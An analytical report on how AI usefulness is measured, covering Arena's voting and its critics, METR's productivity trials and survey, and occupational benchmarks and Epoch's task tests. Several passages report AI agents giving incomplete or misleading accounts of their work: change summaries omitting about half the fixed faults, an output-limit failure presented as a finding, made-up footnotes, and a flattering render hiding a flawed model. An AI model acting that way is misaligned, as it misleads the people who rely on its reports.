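Reviewers pick their own tasks and usually try only a few. A model with a true success rate of 37% would still succeed on all three of a reviewer's tasks about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so three successes can't rule out that a model fails more often than it succeeds. A reviewer's favourite tasks can also be too easy to separate good models. The programmer Simon Willison had early access to the two models that Lambert compared, but he had trouble finding anything they could do that their predecessors couldn't (Willison, 2026).

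The user's skill affects the result too. Mollick could recognise a good business plan, and Carlini knew how to build a test harness, so a beginner probably won't do as well with the same model. A bad result may come from a vague request or a weaker version of the product. One of the Python programmers suspected that ChatGPT had done worse than Gemini because the free version had no reasoning mode. People also misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and METR measured this error in its trials with working programmers.

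Companies decide who gets to try a model before its launch. The newsletter Latent Space reviewed GPT-6 Astra after using more than 20 billion tokens, and concluded that the model could do the work of an AI engineer. The reviewers say they were also testing other companies' models, but wrote about Astra because OpenAI had given them the most generous trial limits. Their review may be fair, but readers heard about Astra first because of those limits.

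Most reviews also leave out ordinary failures. *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) is an exception because it comes with the complete record of a project. A single Claude Sonnet 5 agent wrote a small operating system, together with the compiler, assembler and linker that build it. The operating system took 35 minutes and the tools 6.2 hours. According to the record, the agent found and fixed 113 faults, but only 59 appear in the summaries it wrote of its changes. Forty-five of the 113 produced no error message, including one that made every "b" typed at the keyboard delete the previous character.

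Even so, a single well-documented success still has some value. Anyone who doubts that agents can write a C compiler can download this one and run it.

### Pooling impressions by blind vote

Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, tries to make impressions more reliable by collecting a great many of them. A user types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The names are hidden so that a company's reputation doesn't influence the vote, and the users bring their own questions. Arena then calculates a score for each model from all the votes. If models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that A wins a vote is

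P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%.

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place in Arena's rankings. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were puzzled because they had found it worse than some of the models ranked below it. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and promised to change its rules. People can prefer an answer because it is friendly or neatly laid out, and hiding the models' names doesn't prevent this.

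Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) presented a broader critique based on about 2 million votes. It found that a few companies had tested many private versions of their models and published only the best scores. Meta had tested 27 in a single month before releasing Llama 4. Even if 27 versions are equally good, their scores will differ by chance, and the best score will be about two standard errors too high on average, or 10 points if the standard error is 5.

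Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 downloadable models together had received less than a third. When the researchers trained a model on more of this data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena had stopped showing voters 205 of its 243 public models, but had officially listed only 47 as retired. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a company that competes on the site, and they say they began the study after suspecting its models were getting too few votes.

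Arena replied that private testing was open to any company and that it had published the rules in March 2024. Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in early 2025. Arena estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions adds only about 11 points, enough to win 51.6% of votes against an equal model, and that even this advantage disappears as new votes come in. It also objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model judge, so a gain there doesn't show that a model would win more human votes.

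The reply about chance is convincing if Arena keeps collecting votes on the same model after its release, but it doesn't address the worry that companies learn to please Arena's voters in particular. According to The Decoder, Arena called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. That depends on whether the voters can tell which answer is better. They can judge the tone of an email well, but they may not notice an error in a confident explanation of tax law.

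Arena has since adopted some of its critics' suggestions. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* policy requires a company that launches a model early on the site to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if it isn't. Arena treats scores from private testing as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model, and it keeps a public list of retired models. But companies can still test several private versions and withdraw the ones they don't like, which Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to forbid.

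A vote on one pair of answers also can't show whether an agent will need watching for the next three hours. Arena now has a separate agent ranking that includes measurements of what the agents do. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes one, the share of an agent's commands that fail, though an agent can do the wrong job even when every command succeeds.

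## METR's trials of AI tools with working programmers

A programmer who finishes a job with an AI tool can't know how long the same job would have taken without it. METR measured the difference with a randomised trial in early 2025. When it repeated the trial with newer tools, many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR stopped trusting the method.

### A coin flip for every task

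Earlier trials often gave programmers an artificial exercise. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a simple web server as fast as they could, and those with GitHub Copilot were 56% faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) objects that such a server is unlike most professional work and probably resembles much of the model's training data.

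In METR's trial, 16 developers worked on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, split up anything likely to take more than two hours, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tools they chose, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

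One task was to fix a function that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", the function treated the extra exclamation marks as separate sentences. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was assigned by coin flip to be done without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

The developers had to list their tasks before the coin flip because AI can change how much people produce without making them more productive. Other studies had counted lines of code or pull requests. In METR's trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of predicted work when they could use AI, so a study that counted lines would have reported a large gain. METR measured the change in time instead:

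S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1

An S of −50% means that tasks took half as long with AI. The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and S was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by developers' predictions before the coin flip. The 19% figure corrects for this.

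Before the trial, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. For a job that takes an hour without AI, they thought they had needed 48 minutes when they had needed about 71. Outside experts also expected a large saving, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning researchers a cut of 38%.

The developers' time predictions for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. They could tell a long task from a short one, but not whether AI was helping. This is a serious problem for users' reviews, since any of these developers could have honestly posted that AI had saved them time.

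### What slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five and against six, and too little evidence to decide on the other ten. They warn that the trial was too small to test each explanation properly.

Several of the likelier explanations concern how well the developers knew their projects. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they had a lot of experience with. One said of a specialised part of the code that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". AI could help a good deal on unfamiliar work. Another developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes) for the first time, thought the work would have taken three hours longer without AI. The developers also knew things that nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking line had to stay to keep older software working.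 The model didn't have this information, and the developers found it hard to supply.

The models were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to the code they accepted. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then deleted the result and did the work by hand.

METR labelled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the model's output and 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts and were idle slightly more often.

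These developers could have stopped using AI whenever it slowed them down, so a developer who judged its effect correctly would have lost very little time. Their optimism probably kept them using it. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. Easier work may feel faster, and someone might reasonably accept a slower method that is less tiring. But Becker and colleagues list this among the explanations they couldn't settle.

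The trial is good evidence for the no-net-gain version of the narrow-use claim, at least for experts working on large projects with early-2025 tools. It doesn't show that the tools were useless elsewhere, a limit stated in the paper. Even on these projects, early tests suggested that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution, but they left out documentation or important tests.

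### Objections to the first trial

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but they were slowed down by about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This is evidence against a common objection to results like this, that the developers didn't know how to use the tools, though much longer practice might still have helped.

The developers knew they were in an experiment, and several said this sometimes led them to use AI more than was sensible. The paper is inconsistent on whether this overuse affected the slowdown. Its summary says developers who overused AI and those who used it normally had similar slowdowns, but the caption of the relevant chart says the slowdown was greater for those experimenting or using AI as much as possible.

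Extra work on each task, such as adding tests that developers would otherwise have skipped, doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Developers wrote more lines of code with AI, which is consistent with extra work, but those who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others. Cheating doesn't explain the slowdown either, since METR found only three cases in 54 recordings.

The small number of developers is a bigger problem. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* estimates the results of similar trials with other people and projects. Assuming that the effect of AI varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials, 95% of the results would fall between −55% and +193%. The same analysis puts the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79%. But two careful trials could easily disagree about whether AI saves time, which is a good reason not to treat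 the 19% slowdown as a general property of AI tools.

### The second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025. By then many developers had switched to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work alone for longer. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains the results and why METR doesn't trust them. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. The new recruits' projects were more varied and included smaller and younger ones. METR now paid developers $50 an hour.

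| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time. The evidence of a change since the first trial is a little stronger. If we treat the estimates of +19% and −18% as independent, they differ by slightly more than two standard errors, which would be unusual if nothing had changed. But six of the original developers didn't return, and the ten who did may have differed from them from the start.

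If large, old projects partly caused the slowdown in the first trial, AI should have saved more time for the new developers, who worked on smaller and newer projects. The estimated saving was instead lower than for the returning developers, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance.

Some people online shared the −18% figure as proof that AI now makes programmers 18% more productive. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) objects that METR had said the data were too compromised to give a reliable result. The figure also comes from only ten people.

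### Tasks that never reached the coin flip

Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI. One who had been in the first trial was "torn" because they wanted to help but liked AI too much to give it up. The lower pay probably put others off. According to METR (2026), 30% to 50% of the developers who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20, and said, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed".

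Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI makes the comparison fair only for the tasks developers submit. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI cuts the time by 80% on 30 of them and saves no time on the rest. The true saving is 30 × 0.8 = 24 hours out of 100, or 24%. If the developer withholds those 30 tasks, METR sees only the other 70 and finds no saving, however carefully it measures them.

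If the developer withholds half of the 30, METR sees 85 tasks, of which AI helps with 15. It then finds a saving of 12 hours out of 85, or about 14%. In general, if AI saves a fraction g of the time on a share s of the tasks, and the developer withholds a fraction w of those tasks, the measured saving is

s(1 − w)g / (1 − sw)

These numbers are invented, and the real loss was probably smaller. The 30% to 50% figure is the share of developers who withheld *some* tasks, not the share of tasks they withheld. METR thinks selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, but that the missing developers include the heaviest users of AI, who may be the most interesting to study.

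METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saved. This assumes that AI saves more time on the tasks developers withheld than on those they submitted. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that, because its developers were confident that AI had saved them time and were wrong. A developer in the second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The comparison might reflect a real difference in speed, or mostly a difference in comfort.

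*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, supports METR here. It estimated a speed-up of 6% across all tasks and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. By late 2025 the developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help. If they withheld more of those tasks than others, the trial would have understated the saving. The highest estimated speed-up for any developer was 25%, so the trial does not support claims that AI makes people several times faster, although the people who make such claims are the most likely to have stayed out of the trial.

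Selection continued after tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, because some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI. One developer finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the longest tasks when they can't use AI, the tasks they do finish without it will be shorter than the full set, which makes AI look less useful than it is.

Agents also made it hard to say how long a task had taken. A developer might spend 10 minutes giving an agent instructions, work on something else for 50 minutes while it runs, and then accept the result. If the task would have taken an hour by hand, the calculated saving is 50 minutes when the developer reports 10 minutes of work, and zero when the developer reports 60. Several developers told METR they found it difficult to report their time in these cases.

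METR thinks AI was probably saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states more firmly that the data suggest newer models cause "material acceleration". This conclusion depends partly on conversations with participants, a kind of evidence that was wrong in the first trial. Still, the estimates moved in the same direction, and the missing tasks probably hid some of the gain.

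### Three times as fast, up to twice as valuable

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It published the results in May as *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, which would save two-thirds of the time on each task, far more than METR had measured in either trial.

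The survey also asked three questions about how much more valuable people's work had become with AI. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed to produce last month's value without AI, how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of that value they could have produced without AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

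AI can increase the speed of work more than its value, because people take on new kinds of work when it takes less time. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) separates the speedup on old tasks, the speedup on new tasks and the gain in value. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 days a month analysing data, and AI cuts this to 10. The researcher spends the other 10 days building interactive charts, which would have taken 40 days by hand and add only a fifth as much value as the analysis. AI has doubled the researcher's speed on the analysis and quadrupled it on the charts. The month's output would have taken 60 days without AI, so overall speed has tripled. But the value of that output is only 20% higher, because without AI the researcher would have done the analysis and skipped the charts.

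The same problem affects companies that measure AI's benefits by counting code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. According to METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa doesn't assume that progress also rose eightfold. Under standard economic assumptions, he concludes that individual researchers' gain from coding agents is more than twofold, which would still be large.

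METR doubts that people can answer such questions accurately. Seven respondents gave at least two value estimates of tenfold or more, and METR looked at these seven cases in detail. It found public examples of the work for two of them and is confident that both had overstated the change. Two more described agents doing things that seemed beyond current models. One appeared to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. METR couldn't judge the other two.

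METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about the first trial, so they may have corrected for people's tendency to overestimate how much AI helps them. Alternatively, they may have corrected too much, or their work may suit AI less well. METR weakly favours the first explanation.

Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work about 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, in the middle of METR's first trial, when AI was slowing developers down. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since the survey covered different people and concerned value rather than speed. But respondents made the estimate from memory a year later, and the first trial showed that such estimates can be unreliable even for recent work.

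Selection may have raised the survey's estimates and lowered the second trial's. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, excluding METR's staff and their contacts, who were much more likely to reply. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, and heavy users reported larger gains. People who had tried AI and given up on it had less reason to fill in a long questionnaire about it, although METR paid about 70% of respondents.

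METR also asked what people would sacrifice to keep AI at work for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. Nobody had to give up the money, so the answers may be no more reliable than guesses about productivity. The salaries were also estimates, which Claude Opus 4.6 made from people's employers and locations. And someone might give up pay for a tool that makes work more pleasant but no faster.

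Records of actual use avoid some of these problems because they show what the agent did without relying on anyone's memory. Another project in METR's *Notes* used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's technical staff to look for an upper limit on how much agents raise productivity. But someone still has to estimate how long the work would have taken by hand, and people mostly give agents the jobs that agents are good at.

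### Two models and one script

METR considered randomising people instead of tasks, so that each developer used AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody could then hold back particular tasks, but even more people would refuse to take part, since half the developers would have to give up AI completely. METR would also need more developers to detect an effect, because some people are much faster than others.

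Giving everyone the same task avoids the problem of withheld work. In November 2026, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* described a pilot in which participants had to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further on new data. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time.

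People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours. METR calls this a 1.8-fold speed-up.

Nobody in this pilot had to work without AI, which removed the main reason developers had refused to join the second trial. Participants couldn't choose tasks that suited their model, and METR could judge everyone by the same result. Counting only active time also avoided some of the confusion about what to record while an agent works alone.

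But the pilot doesn't show how much time either model saves compared with working by hand, and Opus 4.6 could have saved a lot of time on this task or none. A single task also can't represent a programmer's whole job. Testing more people on the same script would make the 1.8 figure more precise, but it wouldn't show whether Fable 5 has the same advantage at fixing bugs or designing a new feature. Making a script faster suits agents well because they can run it, time it and try again. The task also leaves out much of what slowed the developers in the first trial, since they worked on large projects they had known for years.

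The 1.8 figure could also correspond to a small difference in the final result, because a slightly better tool can seem to save a lot of time when progress levels off. Suppose people with the older model cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 22 in the first four hours, then to 20 by the end of the eighth. Someone who reaches 20 minutes in 4.4 hours has worked 1.8 times as fast by METR's measure, but is less than two minutes ahead of the others at that point.

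More tasks would help. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes timing people with each new model on a standard set of tasks, such as 50 that take an average of an hour with AI, at a cost of about $10,000 per model. It would estimate how long the tasks take by hand, so that nobody has to work without AI. For example, it estimates that writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, a program that runs JavaScript code, would take 80 hours by hand. Any error in such an estimate would carry over into the result.

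A natural experiment suggests that a better model may matter less in ordinary work than it did in METR's pilot. On June 12, 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and developers using it in Claude Code mostly went back to Opus 4.8. *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated Pipeline Mag article, summarises a study of this period by Yining Hua of Harvard. Developers got their work merged at nearly the same rate as before, and five model upgrades during 2026 brought no reliable increase either.

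Opus 4.8 is newer than the model in METR's pilot, so there was less of a difference to detect. Merging also depends on reviewers, who don't get faster when a programmer's model improves. Hua found a much bigger rise in merged pull requests when developers first started using a coding agent. But the developers weren't randomly assigned agents, and a developer may well start using one just as a busy project begins.

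## Office and freelance work: Epoch AI's own tasks and tests across occupations

Several benchmarks use work from many occupations to test the claim that language models help with code and proofs but little else. Someone could believe this and still accept everything that programmers and mathematicians have found.

### Tests built from paid work

OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, takes its tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and supplied a finished version of each. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the model's version with the human one, without knowing which is which, and decide which is better or whether they are about equally good. A model as good as the experts would win about as many comparisons as it loses.

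GPT-5.2 reached parity within months, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). This is good evidence against the few-tasks version, at least for self-contained tasks. OpenAI has an interest in a high score, but hundreds of experts worked on the benchmark and the comparisons were blind.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers GDPval a poor guide to automation because models matched experts on it, yet the economic effects stayed small. It attributes this mismatch to the need for tests that people can run quickly and often, which favours tidy tasks with a clear end. This explanation is plausible, but small economic effects are weak evidence against a test, since companies can take years to reorganise their work around a new tool.

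OpenAI has since moved on to another version of the benchmark, listed as "v2 (internal)" among the results it published for GPT-6.2 in November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). If the new version's tasks are private, they are less likely to leak into training data, but outsiders can't check the scores.

AI agents do much worse on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects that people completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Import AI (2026) reports that by July 2026 the success rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1%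 for Claude Fable 5.

Fable 5 had no result for some of the projects. *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, in The Decoder, reports that its score would be 14.6% if these counted as failures. That corresponds to 35 successes in 240, so the 16.1% must come from about 217 projects. The 95% confidence interval for 16.1% runs from about 11% to 21%, clearly above the previous autumn's 2.5%. Smaller differences on this test mean little. A score of 2.5% is six projects, and Gemini 3 Pro's 1.25%, which The Decoder remarks is behind much older systems, is three.

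In one project, the agent had to turn a scanned property map, photographs and measurements into a floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of the bathroom. In another, Fable 5 designed a better ring than earlier models, but the ring still looked unprofessional up close. GPT-5.5 made a flawed 3D model of a building but used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the building, and a client who saw only the picture might have accepted the work.

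Both tests compare the model's work with a human's, so most of the gap between parity and 16% probably comes from differences in the kind of work. GDPval's tasks mostly end in documents, spreadsheets and slides, which models can produce by writing text or code. Many freelance projects require an agent to use specialised design software and notice what looks wrong.

### A quarter or 59 percent

Agents' Last Exam is another attempt to cover many occupations. OpenAI includes it among its tests of computer use, in which a model has to operate software. In mid-2026, the leading models completed about a quarter of the tasks. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

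It would be natural to conclude that models had more than doubled their success rate in a few months, but this follows only if both figures count the same thing. The earlier figure is a share of tasks completed. A score can also include partial credit for unfinished tasks. Suppose a model completes 25% of the tasks and earns an average of 45% of the marks on the rest. With partial credit, its score is

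0.25 + 0.75 × 0.45 ≈ 0.59

The same performance would score 25% under one rule and 59% under the other. GPT-6 Astra is much better than its predecessors on other tests, so some of the rise is probably real, but we can't tell how much from the two numbers alone. OpenAI charted the benchmark again when it announced GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz observes that on most of the charts in that announcement, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have similar best scores, but OpenAI's cost far less to run.

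Scores also depend on how hard the designers make the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis with 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. The best model scored 12% when the benchmark launched on November 1. By November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%.

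These scores are low partly because legal and financial tasks normally earn no partial credit. Safety filters also stop some models from attempting certain tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and these tasks count as failures. That is reasonable for measuring how useful a product is, but misleading as a measure of what the model could do without the filters.

Kan and colleagues think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP or from a government list of occupations, as they say GDPval and Agents' Last Exam do. They expect AI's effects to be very uneven, and many tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. They therefore left industries such as government and real estate out of GDPx. That is sensible for comparing the newest models on valuable problems, but it makes GDPx less useful for testing whether models have only a few uses, because a sample of the fields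 where AI matters most can't show how widely it helps.

### Occupations that no benchmark covers

Even the broader benchmarks miss most jobs. In October 2026, Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compared 29 benchmarks with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. The catalogue lists 22 tasks for lawyers, including drafting contracts, presenting evidence in court and supervising assistants. A language model matched each benchmark question to the O*NET tasks it resembled, and Mercor counted a task as covered if it had at least five matches.

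By this measure, the benchmarks cover only 924 tasks, or 4.9% of the total. An occupation counts as covered if even one of its tasks is covered, and 208 of the 923 occupations qualify. Covered occupations have between four and five covered tasks on average, while a typical occupation in the catalogue has about 20 tasks in total.

Coverage is also uneven. The benchmarks cover 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of the 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of the 62 in education and libraries. They cover many of the tasks AI might affect in lawyers' work, but hardly any in the work of legal secretaries or court clerks, which is similarly exposed to AI. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks that benchmarks barely cover or don't cover at all.

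Mercor sells evaluation data, so it benefits if AI companies think they need more tests, and the 29 benchmarks include its own. Its method also tends to lower the figures, because Mercor limited the number of benchmarks for each group of occupations and left out those on which the best models already do very well. A task can therefore look untested when the benchmark that covers it was left out. Mercor acknowledges these problems and calls the results provisional. The 90% estimate also relies on a language model's guesses about how long people spend on each task. O*NET also includes roofers and cooks, whose physical work nobody would expect a test of office software to cover.

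Still, the 4.9% figure would have to be far too low for coverage to be good. Models don't necessarily fail at the work that benchmarks don't cover. Benchmarks can show that models help with more than two occupations, but not yet that they help with most.

### Three tasks from a researcher's own job

An employer can test models on its own work, rather than on more occupations, and judge them as it would judge its staff. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried this on a small scale in February 2026. He chose three tasks and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an agent to do each one.

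The agents failed at all three. Claude Code was asked to rebuild the website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. It produced a working site, but many of the site's predictions differed greatly from the real model's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data that Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments, the article still contained so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again.

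The remaining task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. It takes Ho about two hours and requires little thought. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the post to more than 10,000 subscribers.

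Ho gave agents a 10% chance of succeeding at the website by the end of 2026, 10% for publishing an article and 5% for writing one. He finds writing easier than the website work, but gave it lower odds because companies can't measure good prose as easily as working code and have less to gain from it. He still gave agents a 50% chance of managing all three kinds of work by about early 2029.

Computer use, which caused the trouble with publishing, has since improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, up from 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forty minutes is still slow, and a failure rate above a quarter is too high for an agent that can email 10,000 people.

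### Eleven tasks and an employee's standard

In October, Epoch ran a larger test of six models on 11 tasks from five areas of its work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and received roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

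Epoch graded the results with rubrics based on what it would require from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. On every task, Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

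The models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples or decide what mattered. Downloadable models had trouble even with the well-defined tasks. These results, like the maintainers' reviews of AI patches, support a moderate form of the claim that models do well only on tasks whose results can be checked.

One task required a model to run a small pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended before giving an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A careful researcher would have suspected the limit, raised it and run the experiment again. A busy reader might have missed the mistake, because the 22% figure was correct even though the explanation for it was wrong.

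In a design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's charts but produced one too crowded with information to read. Epoch's designer made a simple chart from the same request. Like Mollick's dull website about Auden, the model's chart shows that a model can include everything someone asked for and still make something that person wouldn't want to publish.

Epoch had also planned to include a basic charting task, but dropped it because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. This is direct evidence that a model is useful to an employer with high standards, but the 65% average doesn't include it. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining tasks will always make models look unable to do the job, however much of it they can do.

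### Why 65% of a rubric isn't 65% of a job

A rubric usually counts requirements, and some requirements take much more work than others. For example, a person might spend five hours on a report, with 10 minutes each on finding the data, formatting a table and writing captions, 30 minutes on drafting the text, and four hours on interpreting the results. A model that does everything except the interpretation meets four of the five requirements and scores 80%, but it has done only 60 of the 300 minutes of work, or 20%.

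Instructing the model and checking its output would use up some or all of the hour saved. Hong and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in their test, and that the models earned points on the easier items. For example, the models could suggest promising research topics but were worse at turning one into an experiment that someone could run.

Failing some requirements can also make the work that meets the others unusable. If an experiment uses the wrong output limit, the charts and text may need replacing even if they accurately describe the faulty data. Graders have a list of what to look for, but a user who doesn't know which third of the work is bad has to check all of it.

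Work that scores below 100% can still be useful. The earlier formula for time saved assumed that a person starts again whenever the model fails, but people often repair the draft instead. Hong and colleagues accept that the models' work can help if someone finds and fixes the errors. They didn't measure how long that takes, so their test doesn't show whether the models would have saved Epoch's staff any time.

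Epoch's results also show how much a score depends on the scoring rule. If Epoch had counted only work that it would accept without changes, as the Remote Labor Index does, the score would have been 0% instead of 65%.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch also publishes a single number for each model's general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. A plain average wouldn't work, because few models have taken every test, and 20% on a hard test can be more impressive than 80% on an easy one. The index instead estimates a capability C for each model, together with a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

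score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. An algorithm searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. The formula has the same form as the one Arena uses to predict votes, except that it compares each model with benchmarks instead of other models. Since every benchmark has its own estimated difficulty, the index can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

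A single score is convenient, but it assumes that one number can describe a model. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164. On a version of the index that uses only software tests, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164, while Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version.

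The estimates also change over time. By October 23, Epoch's overall figures for the same two models were 169 and 166, presumably because Epoch had added more results. Comparing scores published on the same day is therefore safer.

Combining dozens of benchmarks in the index reduces the effect of luck or a leak on any one of them. But if most of them leave out the same skill, such as working out what a colleague really wants, the index will leave it out too.

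### Tied on the index, 17 points apart on the job

In November, both companies had new models. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised "professional outputs that match industry standards". Epoch then tested six models on its own work again, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met its standard for employees on any task.

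GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. These are the results from both rounds, with the models' index scores at about the same time:

| Model | Round | ECI | Share of Epoch's requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
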